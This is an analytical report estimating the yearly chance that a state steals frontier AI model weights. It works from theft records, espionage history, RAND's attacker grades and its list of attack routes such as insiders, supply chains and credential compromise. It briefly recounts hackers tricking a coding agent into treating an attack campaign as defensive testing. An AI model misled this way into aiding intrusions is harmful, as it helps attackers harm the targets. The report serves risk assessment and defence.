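# The annual chance that a state steals a frontier AI model, and the risks of leakage and misuse that follow

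## What is being estimated and how the probabilities fit together

A frontier AI model is at least as capable as the best models that exist when it is made. A handful of companies train most of these models, and many sell access over the internet while keeping the models on servers they control. A foreign intelligence service might want to steal a copy, either to use it or to save its country's developers the cost of catching up. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) treats such a theft as one of three emergencies the US government should plan for. The other two are an AI system escaping human control and someone using a publicly released model to develop biological weapons.

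Nobody has an agreed figure for the annual chance that a state steals a frontier AI model, or for how much such a theft would add to the danger of biological or large-scale cyber attacks. The available numbers include a few measurements, survey answers, prediction market prices and the judgements of single authors, and some are only assumptions made to illustrate a calculation. They often refer to different events, so any estimate has to begin by defining what counts as a theft.

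### What a thief would take

A language model consists of layers of simple processing units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly one unit acts on another. Training software repeatedly adjusts these numbers as the model processes its data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the first stage of training alone uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

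A trained model is stored as a file that can be copied. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the weights and a few similar learned numbers). The file would take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter, or 5.6 at two bytes, which still fits on one large hard drive. Anyone who copies it gets the model without paying to train it. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, compared the costs of training and running models in its study of weight security. Training cost a reported $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. These models are old now, but the gap between training and running costs explains why the file is worth stealing.

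A thief still needs some things that the file does not contain. RAND lists the computing power to run the model and the model's architecture, meaning the layout the weights fit into, though it adds that a thief might infer the architecture from the weights themselves. Hardware is the harder part for a small group, since large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, according to the NTIA (the US government's telecommunications policy agency). Bengio and colleagues also distinguish a model such as GPT-5 from a system such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with an interface, web access and content processing. A thief who wants a working product has to rebuild that surrounding software and find engineers who can keep it running. A state with its own AI industry probably has most of this already, but a criminal group that received the same file might not, so who holds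 the file matters at every later step.

A developer that serves a model over the internet can watch for misuse and close accounts, but it can do neither with a copy on someone else's machines. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes how a thief could also remove the safeguards and distribute an unrestricted version at scale. Nobody could recall that version once many people had copies.

Theft means that a complete, usable copy of the weights leaves the developer's control without permission, whether or not anyone notices. A leak is a later event in which the stolen weights pass beyond the first thief to other groups or to the public. A state can steal a model and keep it secret for years, which counts as a theft but not a leak.

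### Losses that do not count as theft of the weights

Distillation is training one model on another's outputs. A rival can send many questions to a commercial model, collect the answers and train its own model to imitate them. This transfers some of the model's abilities, sometimes many of them, without taking the file that contains its weights. The rival also has to supply a model to train and the chips to train it on. Whether distillation counts as theft is partly a matter of convention. RAND includes it among its 38 ways of attacking a model because its study covers "mimicry" of the weights as well as copying. An estimate that follows RAND's list will therefore be higher than one limited to theft of the file, and states' distillation campaigns are common enough for the difference to matter.

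Research ideas are a separate target from model weights, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares the two. Stolen weights give the thief a capability that can be used without further research. A stolen training method is useless until someone with chips, data and engineers applies it, but it can then improve every model the thief builds afterwards. Ideas are also far easier to smuggle out. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, assumed that a frontier model's weights take up 2 terabytes and a damaging quantity of secrets takes up 1 kilobyte, which is little enough for an employee to memorise.

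Finally, a state can do harm with a model it has not stolen. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes how hackers misused a commercial coding agent in a campaign that came to light in September 2025. The agent's developer was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored them. They wrote a control program around the agent and tricked the model into treating the work as defensive security testing. They used the developer's service and never held the weights, so the developer could in principle cut them off. The baseline for measuring the effect of a theft should include this kind of misuse, because stolen weights add less if a state can already get much of the help it wants through an account.

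### Safety levels and security levels

Safety levels and security levels are often confused. A safety level, such as Anthropic's ASL-3, reflects how dangerous the developer judges a model's abilities could be, and the developer promises protection to match. A security level rates the defences by the class of attacker they should stop. RAND's scale runs from SL1, for amateurs (OC1, for "operational capacity"), to SL5, for the top-priority operations of the strongest states (OC5). The two are easy to confuse because developers often define their safety levels partly by the attackers they promise to protect the model from.

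The chance that a break-in succeeds depends on the defences actually in place. Estimating how likely an ASL-3 model is to be stolen therefore requires knowing what security level the developer has reached, which may be lower than the level it promised. The level can also differ between assets within one company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its research ideas at level 2.

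Security levels also don't come with probabilities. RAND describes SL3 as a system that "can likely thwart" criminal syndicates and insiders, but doesn't quantify "likely". Dean defines each level as a 95% chance of defeating an attempt by the matching class of attacker to steal the weights in under two months. Dean stipulated this figure and nobody has measured it, but it makes the levels usable in calculations.

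### From attempts to a yearly probability

The calculation starts with the annual rate, the expected number of thefts in a year:

annual rate = sum over states of (attempts per year × chance that one attempt succeeds at the security level in force)

For a single named state the sum has one term. The rate can exceed 1, as a probability cannot, so a second step converts it:

yearly probability of at least one theft = 1 − e^(−rate)

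Here e is the constant 2.718. The formula comes from dividing the year into n short intervals, each with a rate/n chance of a theft. The chance of no theft in the whole year is (1 − rate/n)^n, which approaches e^(−rate) as the intervals shrink. The conversion makes little difference for small rates, with a rate of 0.05 giving 4.9%, but a rate of 1 gives 63% and a rate of 2 gives 86%.

Dean's 95% chance of stopping an attempt still leaves a substantial yearly risk if attempts are repeated. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker of the matching class starts a new two-month attempt as soon as the last one ends. Six attempts a year, each with a 5% chance of success, give a rate of 0.3 and a yearly probability of theft of 26%. RAND gives the same warning about its own feasibility scores, which describe a single operation. The chance that at least one operation succeeds is higher where many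 attempts are likely.

The attempt rate and the success rate must define an attempt the same way. An intelligence service may run one operation for a year or more, and its chance of success differs from that of a two-month attempt. The formula also treats attempts as independent, which they rarely are. A service that fails once may keep a foothold for the next try, or it may alert the defender and make the next try harder.

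For a given average rate, uncertainty about the rate lowers the annual probability of theft. An analyst might think the true rate is equally likely to be 0.02 (if the defences hold) or 1 (if they do not). Putting the average rate, 0.51, into the formula gives 40%. The analyst should instead convert each rate to a probability, 2% and 63%, and then average those, which gives 33%. The gap grows as opinions diverge, and opinions on state attackers vary widely. RAND's experts agreed much less about the strongest attackers than about the weaker ones.

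### From a theft to a harm

After a theft there are two routes to a given harm, such as a biological attack. The state may use the model to that end itself, or the weights may leak to someone who does:

risk of harm = chance of theft × [(chance of own use × chance of harm from that use) + (chance of a leak × chance of harm from the leak)]

Every term inside the brackets is a conditional probability, the chance of one event given that an earlier one has happened. With illustrative values of 10% for theft, 10% and 5% for the state's own use, and 20% and 5% for the leak, the state's own use contributes 0.5% and the leak 1%. Multiplying their sum by the chance of theft gives 0.15%, or about one in 670. Halving the chance of theft would halve the result, while halving the chance of a leak would cut it by a third. The sum double-counts cases in which both routes end in harm, but the error is too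 small to matter at values like these. The result includes harm from one year's thefts that occurs several years later.

The harm terms should include only the harm that the theft adds. Some attacks would happen anyway, and some attackers would manage with a model that anyone can download. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent tests. If that lag holds, a leaked model gives its new owners an advantage for some months, until a similar model is available for free. The lag may differ between skills. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that on ExploitBench, a test of writing working attacks on a widely used browser engine, Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for the previous best open-weight model, but remained well behind the best closed models.

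### Converting forecasts over several years

Forecasters usually give a chance of theft by some date. To escape theft for T years a developer must escape it in each of them, so if P is the chance over the whole period and every year carries the same risk,

yearly probability = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

A 50% chance over four years becomes 1 − 0.5^(1/4), or about 16% a year. Dividing by four gives 12.5%, which is too low because the risk in later years applies only if no theft has happened yet.

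The assumption that the chance is the same every year is strong. Yearly chances of 5%, 10%, 20% and 27% also combine to give 50% over four years, and a forecaster who expects states to take a growing interest in AI may have a similar pattern in mind. The annual figure also depends on the starting date. Dean reports a poll of security professionals on whether a state would steal a frontier US model before 2030. An answer of 80% (an invented figure to show the arithmetic) means about 29% a year if the respondent gave it in April 2025, and 33% a year if they gave it at the start of 2026, when four years remained.

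### Why the event needs a name

An annual probability of theft is hard to interpret unless we know which developers it covers. The natural unit is the developer-year, meaning one frontier developer exposed to theft for one year. If five developers each face a rate of 0.05 per developer-year, the chance that at least one of them loses a model in a given year is 22%, more than four times the chance for any single developer. This calculation may mislead because it assumes the thefts are independent, while a state that has stolen one good model has less reason to steal another.

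It also matters whether the copy is complete, because part of a weight file may be useless. A network intrusion that doesn't reach the file is not a theft. RAND scores the feasibility of attacks from 1 to 5, but it counts an attack as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even when other steps must follow. It also assumes, in most cases, that the victim has only basic defences. Reading the scores as chances of theft from a well-guarded developer would therefore overstate the risk.

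The widest gap is between the probability of a theft and the probability of a theft that becomes public. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. A year and a half earlier, RAND had counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had leaked irreversibly. These findings are compatible because RAND counted weights that got out by any route, not only theft. Neither shows how many thefts have stayed secret, and many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. If one theft in four became public within the year, which is also an assumption, a true yearly probability of 16% would appear as about 4% in a forecast that counts only publicly reported thefts.

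## The record of thefts so far and what it implies

Bengio and colleagues found that no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed by December 2025. A year later, this is still true of the frontier developers, none of which has reported losing a model, but it may no longer be true of AI companies in general. In October 2026 intruders twice broke into Fireworks AI, a US company that runs models for other businesses, and apparently reached some of its customers' model weights.

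### The Fireworks break-ins

Fireworks discovered the first break-in on 6 October. Someone had used internal credentials to get into customers' accounts, and the company said at first that it had no evidence of access to models, training data or queries, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). On 9 November it revised this in a new notice, saying that the intruders had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts and linking the attack to a criminal group, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

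According to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026), the second break-in began on 23 October, when attackers compromised a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and a day later they used it to reach those machines and run their own program. The Russian business publication Инк and *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen* (Seyfferth, 2026) both list model weights among the compromised data.

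Neither break-in shows that a state has stolen a frontier model. Fireworks described the models in the first break-in as incomplete, and "compromised" may mean only that someone could have copied the data, not that someone did. The company mainly serves open-weight models, so many of the affected files were probably customers' adapted versions of models that anyone can download. Fireworks blamed criminals for the first attack and has not said who carried out the second.

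The case is more useful as evidence about detection. Fireworks knew about the break-in and had hired professional investigators, but it still took nearly five weeks to move from "no evidence" to a list that included models. A developer that hasn't noticed a break-in would have no reason to investigate.

Fireworks was one of many victims that month. Read and McCarthy (2026), in *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms*, counted nine such platforms that disclosed incidents in October, and Infobae puts the total at 14 by early November. In several of these attacks, the intruders wanted access keys, which let them run commercial models at the victim's expense or resell the access. One stolen key was used to make about 800,000 calls in 30 hours. Victims of key theft tend to find out because the charges appear on their bill. Greig cites cases in which the fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in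 a day. Copying a weight file generates no such bill and leaves the original in place, so the number of known key thefts is a poor guide to the number of weight thefts.

### Break-ins that stopped short of the weights

Frontier developers have had several security failures of their own. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The New York Times, which revealed the breach in July 2024, reported that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. A count of public incidents at the end of 2023 would therefore have missed this breach.

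Bengio and colleagues also mention an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. Microsoft has disclosed two such cases involving state-linked groups, one Chinese and one Russian. The Russian group, which the US government attributes to Russia's foreign intelligence service, guessed the password of an old test account in November 2023 and then read senior managers' email. Microsoft noticed in January 2024 and later said that the group had used what it found to reach some source code. The group seems to have started by looking for what Microsoft knew about it, and there is no public sign that it wanted model weights. Even so, a state service had access for weeks to the systems of a company that was then running OpenAI's models in its data centres.

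Insiders have taken valuable material too. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Over about a year from May 2022, he copied documents to a personal account while setting up a company in China. The documents described the chips and software that Google's AI data centres use to train models, but they did not include a trained model.

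A later case at OpenAI is still before the courts. On 13 October 2026 the US Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, whom it accuses of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reports that he also allegedly used an internal AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. Former staff said they had warned for years that outsiders, including foreign governments, could easily learn about the company's technology. Lebanon24's *بعد فضيحة إنفيديا… من يحمي أسرار الذكاء الاصطناعي الأميركي؟*, which summarises a Vox report, says OpenAI has so far seen no indication that the engineer improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. The same article says people from a start-up called Cathedral got into Anthropic's Slack, its internal messaging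 service, in less than 12 hours.

In April 2026 unauthorised users gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations because of its hacking abilities. They could send requests to the model but did not have its weights.

The intruders obtained conversations, email, documents and the use of a model, but they are not known to have obtained any weights. Developers may guard the weights better than their chat systems, or people may notice a lost document or a strange account more readily than a copied file. We can't tell from the record which explanation is right. Outsiders and disloyal employees get past these companies' outer defences fairly often, but none of these cases is known to have been an attempt on the weights, so we can't use them to estimate how often such attempts succeed.

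### The Khanna letters

The developers hold better data. On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley and is the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their models' weights, and for details of their defences, according to Alper's Reuters report, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*.

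None of the companies immediately replied to Reuters, and none appears to have published an answer since. Khanna's party did not control the House when he wrote, so he could not compel them to answer. The companies also have commercial reasons to say little. NDTV reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic are planning very large stock market listings.

Full answers would include the number of attempts, which is needed to calculate the annual rate and is missing from the public record. Suppose the five companies reported 30 attempts over three years and no successes. Those data would be hard to reconcile with a success rate above about 10% per attempt. The upper bound on past thefts would not fall, because two attempts per company per year at 10% each give 0.2 thefts per company per year, the same bound that the absence of known thefts already gives. Knowing the number of attempts would help with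 forecasting, since an analyst who expected attempts to double could double the rate. The answers would cover only the attempts that the companies had noticed.

### What zero known thefts can show

Until such answers appear, an estimate from the record has to start from zero known thefts. Take the five companies that received Khanna's letters and the three years from 2024 to 2026, which makes 15 developer-years. If thefts occur at a constant rate r per developer-year and every theft becomes known, the chance of seeing none is

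chance of no known theft = e^(−15r)

A rate of 0.02 gives a 74% chance of a clean record, while a rate of 0.2 gives a 5% chance. The clean record is therefore evidence against high rates but provides little information about low ones.

The rule of three turns this into an upper bound on the theft rate, r. The bound is the rate at which a clean record over 15 developer-years would have a 5% chance of occurring, so e^(−15r) = 0.05. This gives r = ln(20)/15. Since ln(20) is about 3, the bound is about 3/15, or 0.20 per developer-year. At that rate, a developer has an 18% chance of losing a model in a given year. The true rate could be far lower, even close to zero, so 0.20 should not be read as a best guess.

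A best guess requires a prior, meaning a statement of how plausible each possible rate was before anyone looked at the record. Harold Jeffreys, a British mathematician and geophysicist, proposed a standard rule for choosing one when little is known in advance. For a rate of this kind, his rule makes the plausibility of r proportional to 1/√r, which favours small rates without excluding large ones. Multiplying by the chance of a clean record gives

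plausibility of r after seeing no thefts ∝ r^(−1/2) × e^(−15r)

The mean of this distribution is 0.5/15, or 3.3% per developer-year. The median is lower, at 1.5%, because a small chance of a high rate raises the mean.

This result depends almost entirely on the prior. The mean is the number of known thefts plus one half, divided by the developer-years, so with no known thefts the numerator is just the one half that the Jeffreys prior adds. A flat prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible at the start, adds 1 instead and gives 6.7%. Both priors are conventional, and neither uses any knowledge of espionage. If one theft from these three years came to light, the Jeffreys mean would triple to 10%.

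For the field as a whole, the Jeffreys mean gives 5 × 0.033 thefts a year, or about one every six years. Averaging over the possible rates gives a 13% chance of at least one theft in a year, slightly less than the 15% from converting the mean rate directly.

These figures assume that every theft becomes known. If only half do, 15 developer-years provide only as much evidence as 7.5 would with perfect detection, and both the mean and the upper bound double.

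| Method | Thefts that become known | Rate per developer-year | Yearly chance of at least one theft among five developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys prior, mean | all | 0.033 | 13% |
| Jeffreys prior, mean | half | 0.067 | 23% |
| Flat prior, mean | all | 0.067 | 25% |
| Flat prior, mean | half | 0.13 | 40% |
| Rule of three, upper bound | all | 0.20 | 63% |
| Rule of three, upper bound | half | 0.40 | 86% |

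Everything in the table follows from the absence of a known theft and from assumptions about the prior and about detection. The number of developers adds less information than it seems to. If we treat the field as a single target watched for three years, we get the same field-wide rates, 0.5/3 and 3/3, so the last column rests on three years of data.

Comparing two theft rates directly avoids the need to choose a prior. With perfect detection, a record with no known thefts is about 15 times as likely at a rate of 0.02 as at 0.2, so someone who had thought the two equally plausible should now strongly favour the lower one. If half of thefts become known, the factor drops to about 4. Between rates of 0.01 and 0.05, it is less than 2 even with perfect detection, and much of the disagreement about a well-defended developer could fall within that range.

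The count of 15 developer-years is also on the high side, because Meta gave away the weights of its main models for much of the period and so had little to steal. Leaving Meta out reduces the total to 12 and raises the upper bound to 0.25.

A constant rate is also a doubtful assumption, because models have become more valuable and attackers' tools have improved. The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* reports a Reuters survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms, most of which saw breaches increase sharply in October 2026. Many put the rise at 30% to 100%, compared with a year earlier or the rest of 2026. The survey covers breaches of all kinds of organisations, so it doesn't measure state attacks on AI developers, and those developers may have improved their defences. But if attempts to steal weights grew by the same proportion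 and were as likely to succeed as before, a rate of 0.033 would rise to between 0.043 and 0.067.

### Thefts that nobody has reported

The assumption that half of thefts become known is only an illustration, and the results depend heavily on it. A theft reaches the public record only if someone notices the intrusion, works out that the weights were copied, and tells the public. Fireworks had trouble working out whether weights were copied, and OpenAI did not tell the public about an intrusion in 2023. If each of the three steps happened 80% of the time, about half of all thefts would become known.

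The true share of thefts that become known could be much lower for a skilled state service, as many of the experts RAND interviewed suggested. If it were one in ten, 15 developer-years would count as only 1.5. The upper bound would then rise to 2 thefts per developer per year, and the absence of known thefts would rule out almost nothing.

Delays before thefts become known weaken the record further. If every theft became known, but only after a year, the most recent year would contribute no evidence, leaving 10 developer-years and an upper bound of 0.30. That year also matters most for a forecast, because its models and defences are closest to those of the year ahead.

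### Espionage as a reference class

Because the prior matters so much, it makes sense to look for a better one in the history of espionage. People who expect states to steal AI models can cite the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter and the Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

The F-35 theft resembles weight theft in how it was carried out. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2009 that intruders had copied several terabytes of data on the aircraft's design and electronics. Former officials traced the attack to China, which denied involvement. A large model's weights take up a similar amount of space, so the case suggests that a state can copy that much data out of a defended network. The intruders reportedly got in through contractors, much as attackers reached Fireworks' machines through its cloud provider.

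The F-35 was an easier target in other ways. The programme spread its data over many suppliers in several countries, and a thief could use any part of it, whereas part of a weight file may not be useful. But the programme kept its most sensitive data on computers without an internet connection, and the intruders reportedly did not get it. A developer can't isolate its weights so completely while it serves the model to customers, although it can limit how many machines hold them. After the theft, China still needed engines, materials and years of testing to build a comparable aircraft, while a state with enough chips could run a stolen model within days or weeks. That makes weights more tempting to steal and probably raises the number of attempts.

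Insiders stole secrets from the Manhattan Project. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed that design. Fuchs confessed only in January 1950. Another Los Alamos physicist, Theodore Hall, also passed on secrets, and the public did not learn about him until the 1990s. These leaks happened even though the project censored mail and restricted what its staff could tell one another, so strict government security does not by itself stop a determined state with sympathisers inside. The delays also support a low estimate of the share of thefts that become known quickly.

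The atomic spies, however, stole knowledge, in the form of notes, sketches and memories. The closest equivalent in AI is the theft of research ideas. Nobody can memorise several terabytes of weights, so an insider has to move the file past any controls the developer has placed on copying. The Manhattan Project is therefore better evidence about the theft of training methods than of weights.

Selection also biases both examples, which people remember because the thefts succeeded and became known. If rival states targeted 20 secret programmes for ten years each and stole from six of them, the true rate would be 6 thefts in 200 programme-years, or 3% a year. But if only four of those thefts later came to light, a list of famous thefts would show four targets and four successes. Omitting failed attempts makes theft look too easy, while omitting successes that stayed secret makes it look too hard,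 and nobody knows how many there are of either.

British codebreaking in the Second World War shows that the success of an attempt to steal a secret depends heavily on which state is trying. Thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park, where Britain read messages that Germany had encrypted with its Enigma machines. Germany had strong reason to find out that Britain was reading them, but it kept using Enigma until the end of the war. The Soviet Union had an agent, John Cairncross, inside Bletchley Park. A list of famous thefts would include the Soviet success but omit the German failure.

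History can still serve as a prior with a stated weight. An analyst might count the wartime Manhattan Project as roughly one theft in five programme-years and add that to the AI record. With perfect detection, this gives 1/(5 + 15), or 5% per developer-year. If half of the AI thefts become known, it gives 1/(5 + 7.5), or 8%. A less selective history, such as the imaginary one with a 3% rate, would count as about one theft in 33 programme-years and lower the two results to 2.1% and 2.5%. In this example, the choice of history changes the estimate by a factor of two to three, at least as much as choosing between the Jeffreys and flat priors does.

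## How weights could be stolen and what each security level should stop

To tell a well-defended developer from a careless one, an analyst has to look at the ways into a developer's systems and what blocks each of them, because neither the clean record nor the history of espionage shows the difference. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the source of the OC and SL grades, is the fullest public account of these routes and defenses. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including national security officials and senior security staff from frontier AI companies.

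### Five grades of attacker

RAND grades operations rather than organisations, so the same intelligence service can run an OC4 or an OC5 operation, depending on the resources it commits. The figures below are rough upper limits for one operation.

| Grade | Typical attacker | People | Duration | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | 1 | Several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 |
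| OC3 | Crime syndicates; company insiders | 10 | Several months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state services | 100 | One year | $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 | Several years | $1 billion |

Insiders are a poor fit for the third row because they have much less money and expertise than a crime syndicate, though they start with access. RAND groups the two because stopping either takes a similar investment.

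The budgets exclude whatever the attacker already owns. A state that has spent decades building hacking tools and wiretaps pays little extra to use them on one more target, which is why RAND warns against judging a system's safety by what an attack would cost from scratch. The leading cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. An AI developer could therefore face OC4 operations routinely, while a state would use an OC5 operation only if it ranked the model among its few most important targets.

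### Nine kinds of route

RAND included a route among its 38 if it had found real attacks of that kind, if most of the experts who commented thought the route was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for unpublicized cases. The table shows the range of feasibility scores within each category for the three strongest grades of attacker.

| Category (number of routes) | What it covers | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
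|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Flaws in software | 2–4 | 4–5 | 5 |
| Compromising credentials (4) | Passwords, keys and other proofs of identity | 3–5 | 3–5 | 4–5 |
| Undermining access control (4) | Weak encryption or permission systems | 1–2 | 2–3 | 2–4 |
| Bypassing the main defences (3) | Wrong settings, less secure copies | 2–3 | 3–5 | 3–5 |
| AI-specific routes (5) | Flaws in machine-learning software; rebuilding or imitating a model from its answers | 1–4 | 2–5 | 3–5 |
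| Hard-to-reach data and networks (3) | Wiretaps, stray signals from equipment, isolated networks | 1–2 | 2–4 | 3–5 |
| Physical access (7) | Anything from an unguarded room to a military takeover | 1–4 | 1–4 | 2–5 |
| Supply chain (3) | Suppliers' products, code and staff | 2–4 | 3–5 | 4–5 |
| Human intelligence (5) | Bribery, extortion, planted employees, pressure on the company | 1–4 | 3–4 | 5 |

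Each score represents a range of probabilities. A score of 1 means that a single operation has up to a 20% chance of success by that route, a 3 means 40% to 60%, and a 5 means more than 80%. The scores are based on expert judgement. RAND collected estimates, showed the experts the results and revised them after further comments and workshops. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and RAND describes the final scores as a rough centre of opinion rather than an average.

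Amateurs have a better than 20% chance of success on 10 of the 38 routes, OC3 attackers on 29, and top-priority state operations (OC5) on all 38. The number of routes with a chance above 80% rises from two at OC3 to nine at OC4 and 20 at OC5. On nine routes, only state operations have a better than 20% chance, although RAND's text counts eight. These routes include planting an employee and gaining a hold over the company through investment. Lower-priority state operations (OC4) already have a better than 60% chance on routes that exploit software flaws, so the extra resources of an OC5 operation make more difference on other routes. For example, OC5 operations have a better than 80% chance on all five human routes, while OC4 operations don't reach that level on any of them.

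These scores can't simply be combined into a chance of theft, because each covers a single step against basic defences and an operation usually needs several steps. If three independent steps had chances of 80%, 60% and 50%, all three would succeed 24% of the time. An attacker who fails can also try another route, and two such routes, if independent, would give a 42% chance that at least one succeeds. These inputs are invented, but they show how the chance of theft can be moderate even when many of the scores are five.

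RAND warns that its scores may be too low, partly because states use methods that outsiders discover only years later. Most of the analysis also assumes that the attacker is a foreign state acting in secret. A developer would find it much harder to protect the weights from its own government.

### What each level adds

Each security level includes the protections of the levels below it. SL1 is ordinary modern practice, such as two-factor authentication, and RAND considers it adequate only against trivial attacks. SL2 applies the industry's best practice throughout the company. The company keeps the weights on servers and off laptops, logs every sensitive use of them, and has outside specialists test its defences. SL2 does not address threats from insiders, although RAND names them as one of the biggest risks to a company at this level.

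At SL3, fewer people may work with the weights, and those who do must use software that makes copying difficult. The company also monitors for unusual activity, holds its suppliers to a similar standard and maintains two independent layers of defence. At SL4, the company stops relying on software at critical points and builds the restrictions into hardware. These include a limit on how fast data can leave, and confidential computing, in which the processor protects the weights even while a program is using them. SL4 requires four independent layers of defence.

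SL5 calls for eight. Apart from the copies serving customers, the weights are kept on a network with no connection to the outside world, under rules that prevent even authorised staff from taking large amounts of data out. In 2024 RAND judged that no developer could yet reach SL5 and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

RAND introduces a defence against a route only at the level whose matching attacker first scores above 1 on it, which leaves a gap at each level. A developer can therefore meet SL3 without specific protection against the nine routes that score 1 at OC3, even though a state might use any of them. The clearest example is planting employees, which scores 1 at OC3, 3 at OC4 and 5 at OC5.

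The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Any estimate of the chance of state theft depends on this point, so it is open to the same disagreement.

### Why insiders and suppliers get past the outer defences

Most defences against outside hackers work by distinguishing authorised people and programs from unauthorised ones. Employees with legitimate access and programs from trusted suppliers count as authorised, so they can operate inside those defences.

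Suppose, for illustration, that security layers are independent and an attacker gets through each one 30% of the time. Two layers would let through 9% of operations, four would let through 0.8%, and eight would let through about one in 15,000. If an employee's job already gives them access through three of four layers, they only have to get through the last, and their chance of success is back to 30%. A compromised product has a similar effect if several layers depend on it, because those layers then fail together.

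An employee may not know whom they are helping, because foreign intelligence services can pose as someone else and choose a story that suits the employee's views. Careless staff also create risk, and screening for disloyalty won't find them.

The number of people with access matters a great deal. Dean assumed that about 1,000 employees of a leading US company could work with the weights in December 2024, and put such companies at level 2 partly for that reason. Dean also assumed that 0.5% of the staff with access to important research secrets were leaking to the other side, by loose analogy with the Manhattan Project. If the same share applied to people with access to the weights,

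chance of at least one compromised person among n = 1 − 0.995^n

This gives 99% for 1,000 people, 63% for 200 and 10% for 20. The chance of theft is lower, because a compromised employee still has to get the file past the controls on copying. The arithmetic explains why some of RAND's experts insisted on cutting access to the low tens of people, though others called that unnecessary or unworkable. Better software could narrow the dispute, since most researchers need to use a model but don't need to read the whole file.

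The SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, shows how organisations can be attacked through a supplier. The attackers hid malicious code in updates to widely used network software, and the victims included Microsoft, Intel and the US agency responsible for civilian cyber defence. Installing updates promptly is one of the most basic protections against known flaws, but in this case it also installed the malicious code. Earlier, the CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and weakened the devices it sold, so customers could lose their secrets even if they followed every rule for using the machines.

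Even a network designed to be isolated may not be fully isolated in practice. One expert told RAND that supposedly isolated classified networks had about 300 unintended communications with the outside a year. A state intelligence service that can wait for such a lapse, or cause one, has a way in that a criminal group would rarely find.

### Reading a security level as a probability

Dean's 95% standard implies a 26% yearly chance of theft if an intelligence service makes six independent two-month attempts. But Dean also keeps RAND's description of an OC4 operation as lasting a year. If the service instead spends ten months preparing and makes one serious attempt, the yearly chance is 5%. Dean's definition allows either reading, though the yearly figures differ by a factor of about five.

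In informal debate about "state-proof" security, one person has suggested a stricter interpretation of SL5, in which even a top-priority Chinese effort has an 80% to 90% chance of failing over two years. Top priority means one of the three most important cyber operations of the year. If the risk is constant, the yearly chance of theft is 5% to 11% (1 − √0.9 to 1 − √0.8). For comparison with Dean's version, the defender would need a 98% to 99% chance of preventing theft in each two-month period.

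A serious objection is that no real measures would achieve this, for two reasons. A model in daily use has to sit on working machines, which a determined state can attack for the full two years. Companies, on this view, also won't accept the isolation and supply-chain controls that SL5 requires, and will instead adopt something weaker and call it equivalent. Nobody has tried the full set of measures on a frontier model, so the public record can't settle whether they would work. The second reason is easier to accept, given how much SL5 would restrict ordinary work. A yearly chance of 5% to 11% is therefore better treated as a target than as a description of any existing developer.

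RAND does not quantify "likely", so the risks could be much higher. US intelligence agencies use that word for probabilities of 55% to 80%. RAND did not adopt their scale, but if it meant something similar, 20% to 45% of OC4 operations against an SL4 developer would succeed in stealing its weights.

| Reading of the level | Type of number | Yearly chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| 95% success per two months, six attempts | Dean's stipulation | 26% |
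| 95% success against one year-long operation | Dean's stipulation, read differently | 5% |
| 80–90% success over two years (SL5 only) | One person's judgement | 5–11% |
| "Likely" as US intelligence agencies use it, one operation a year | Illustrative assumption | 20–45% |

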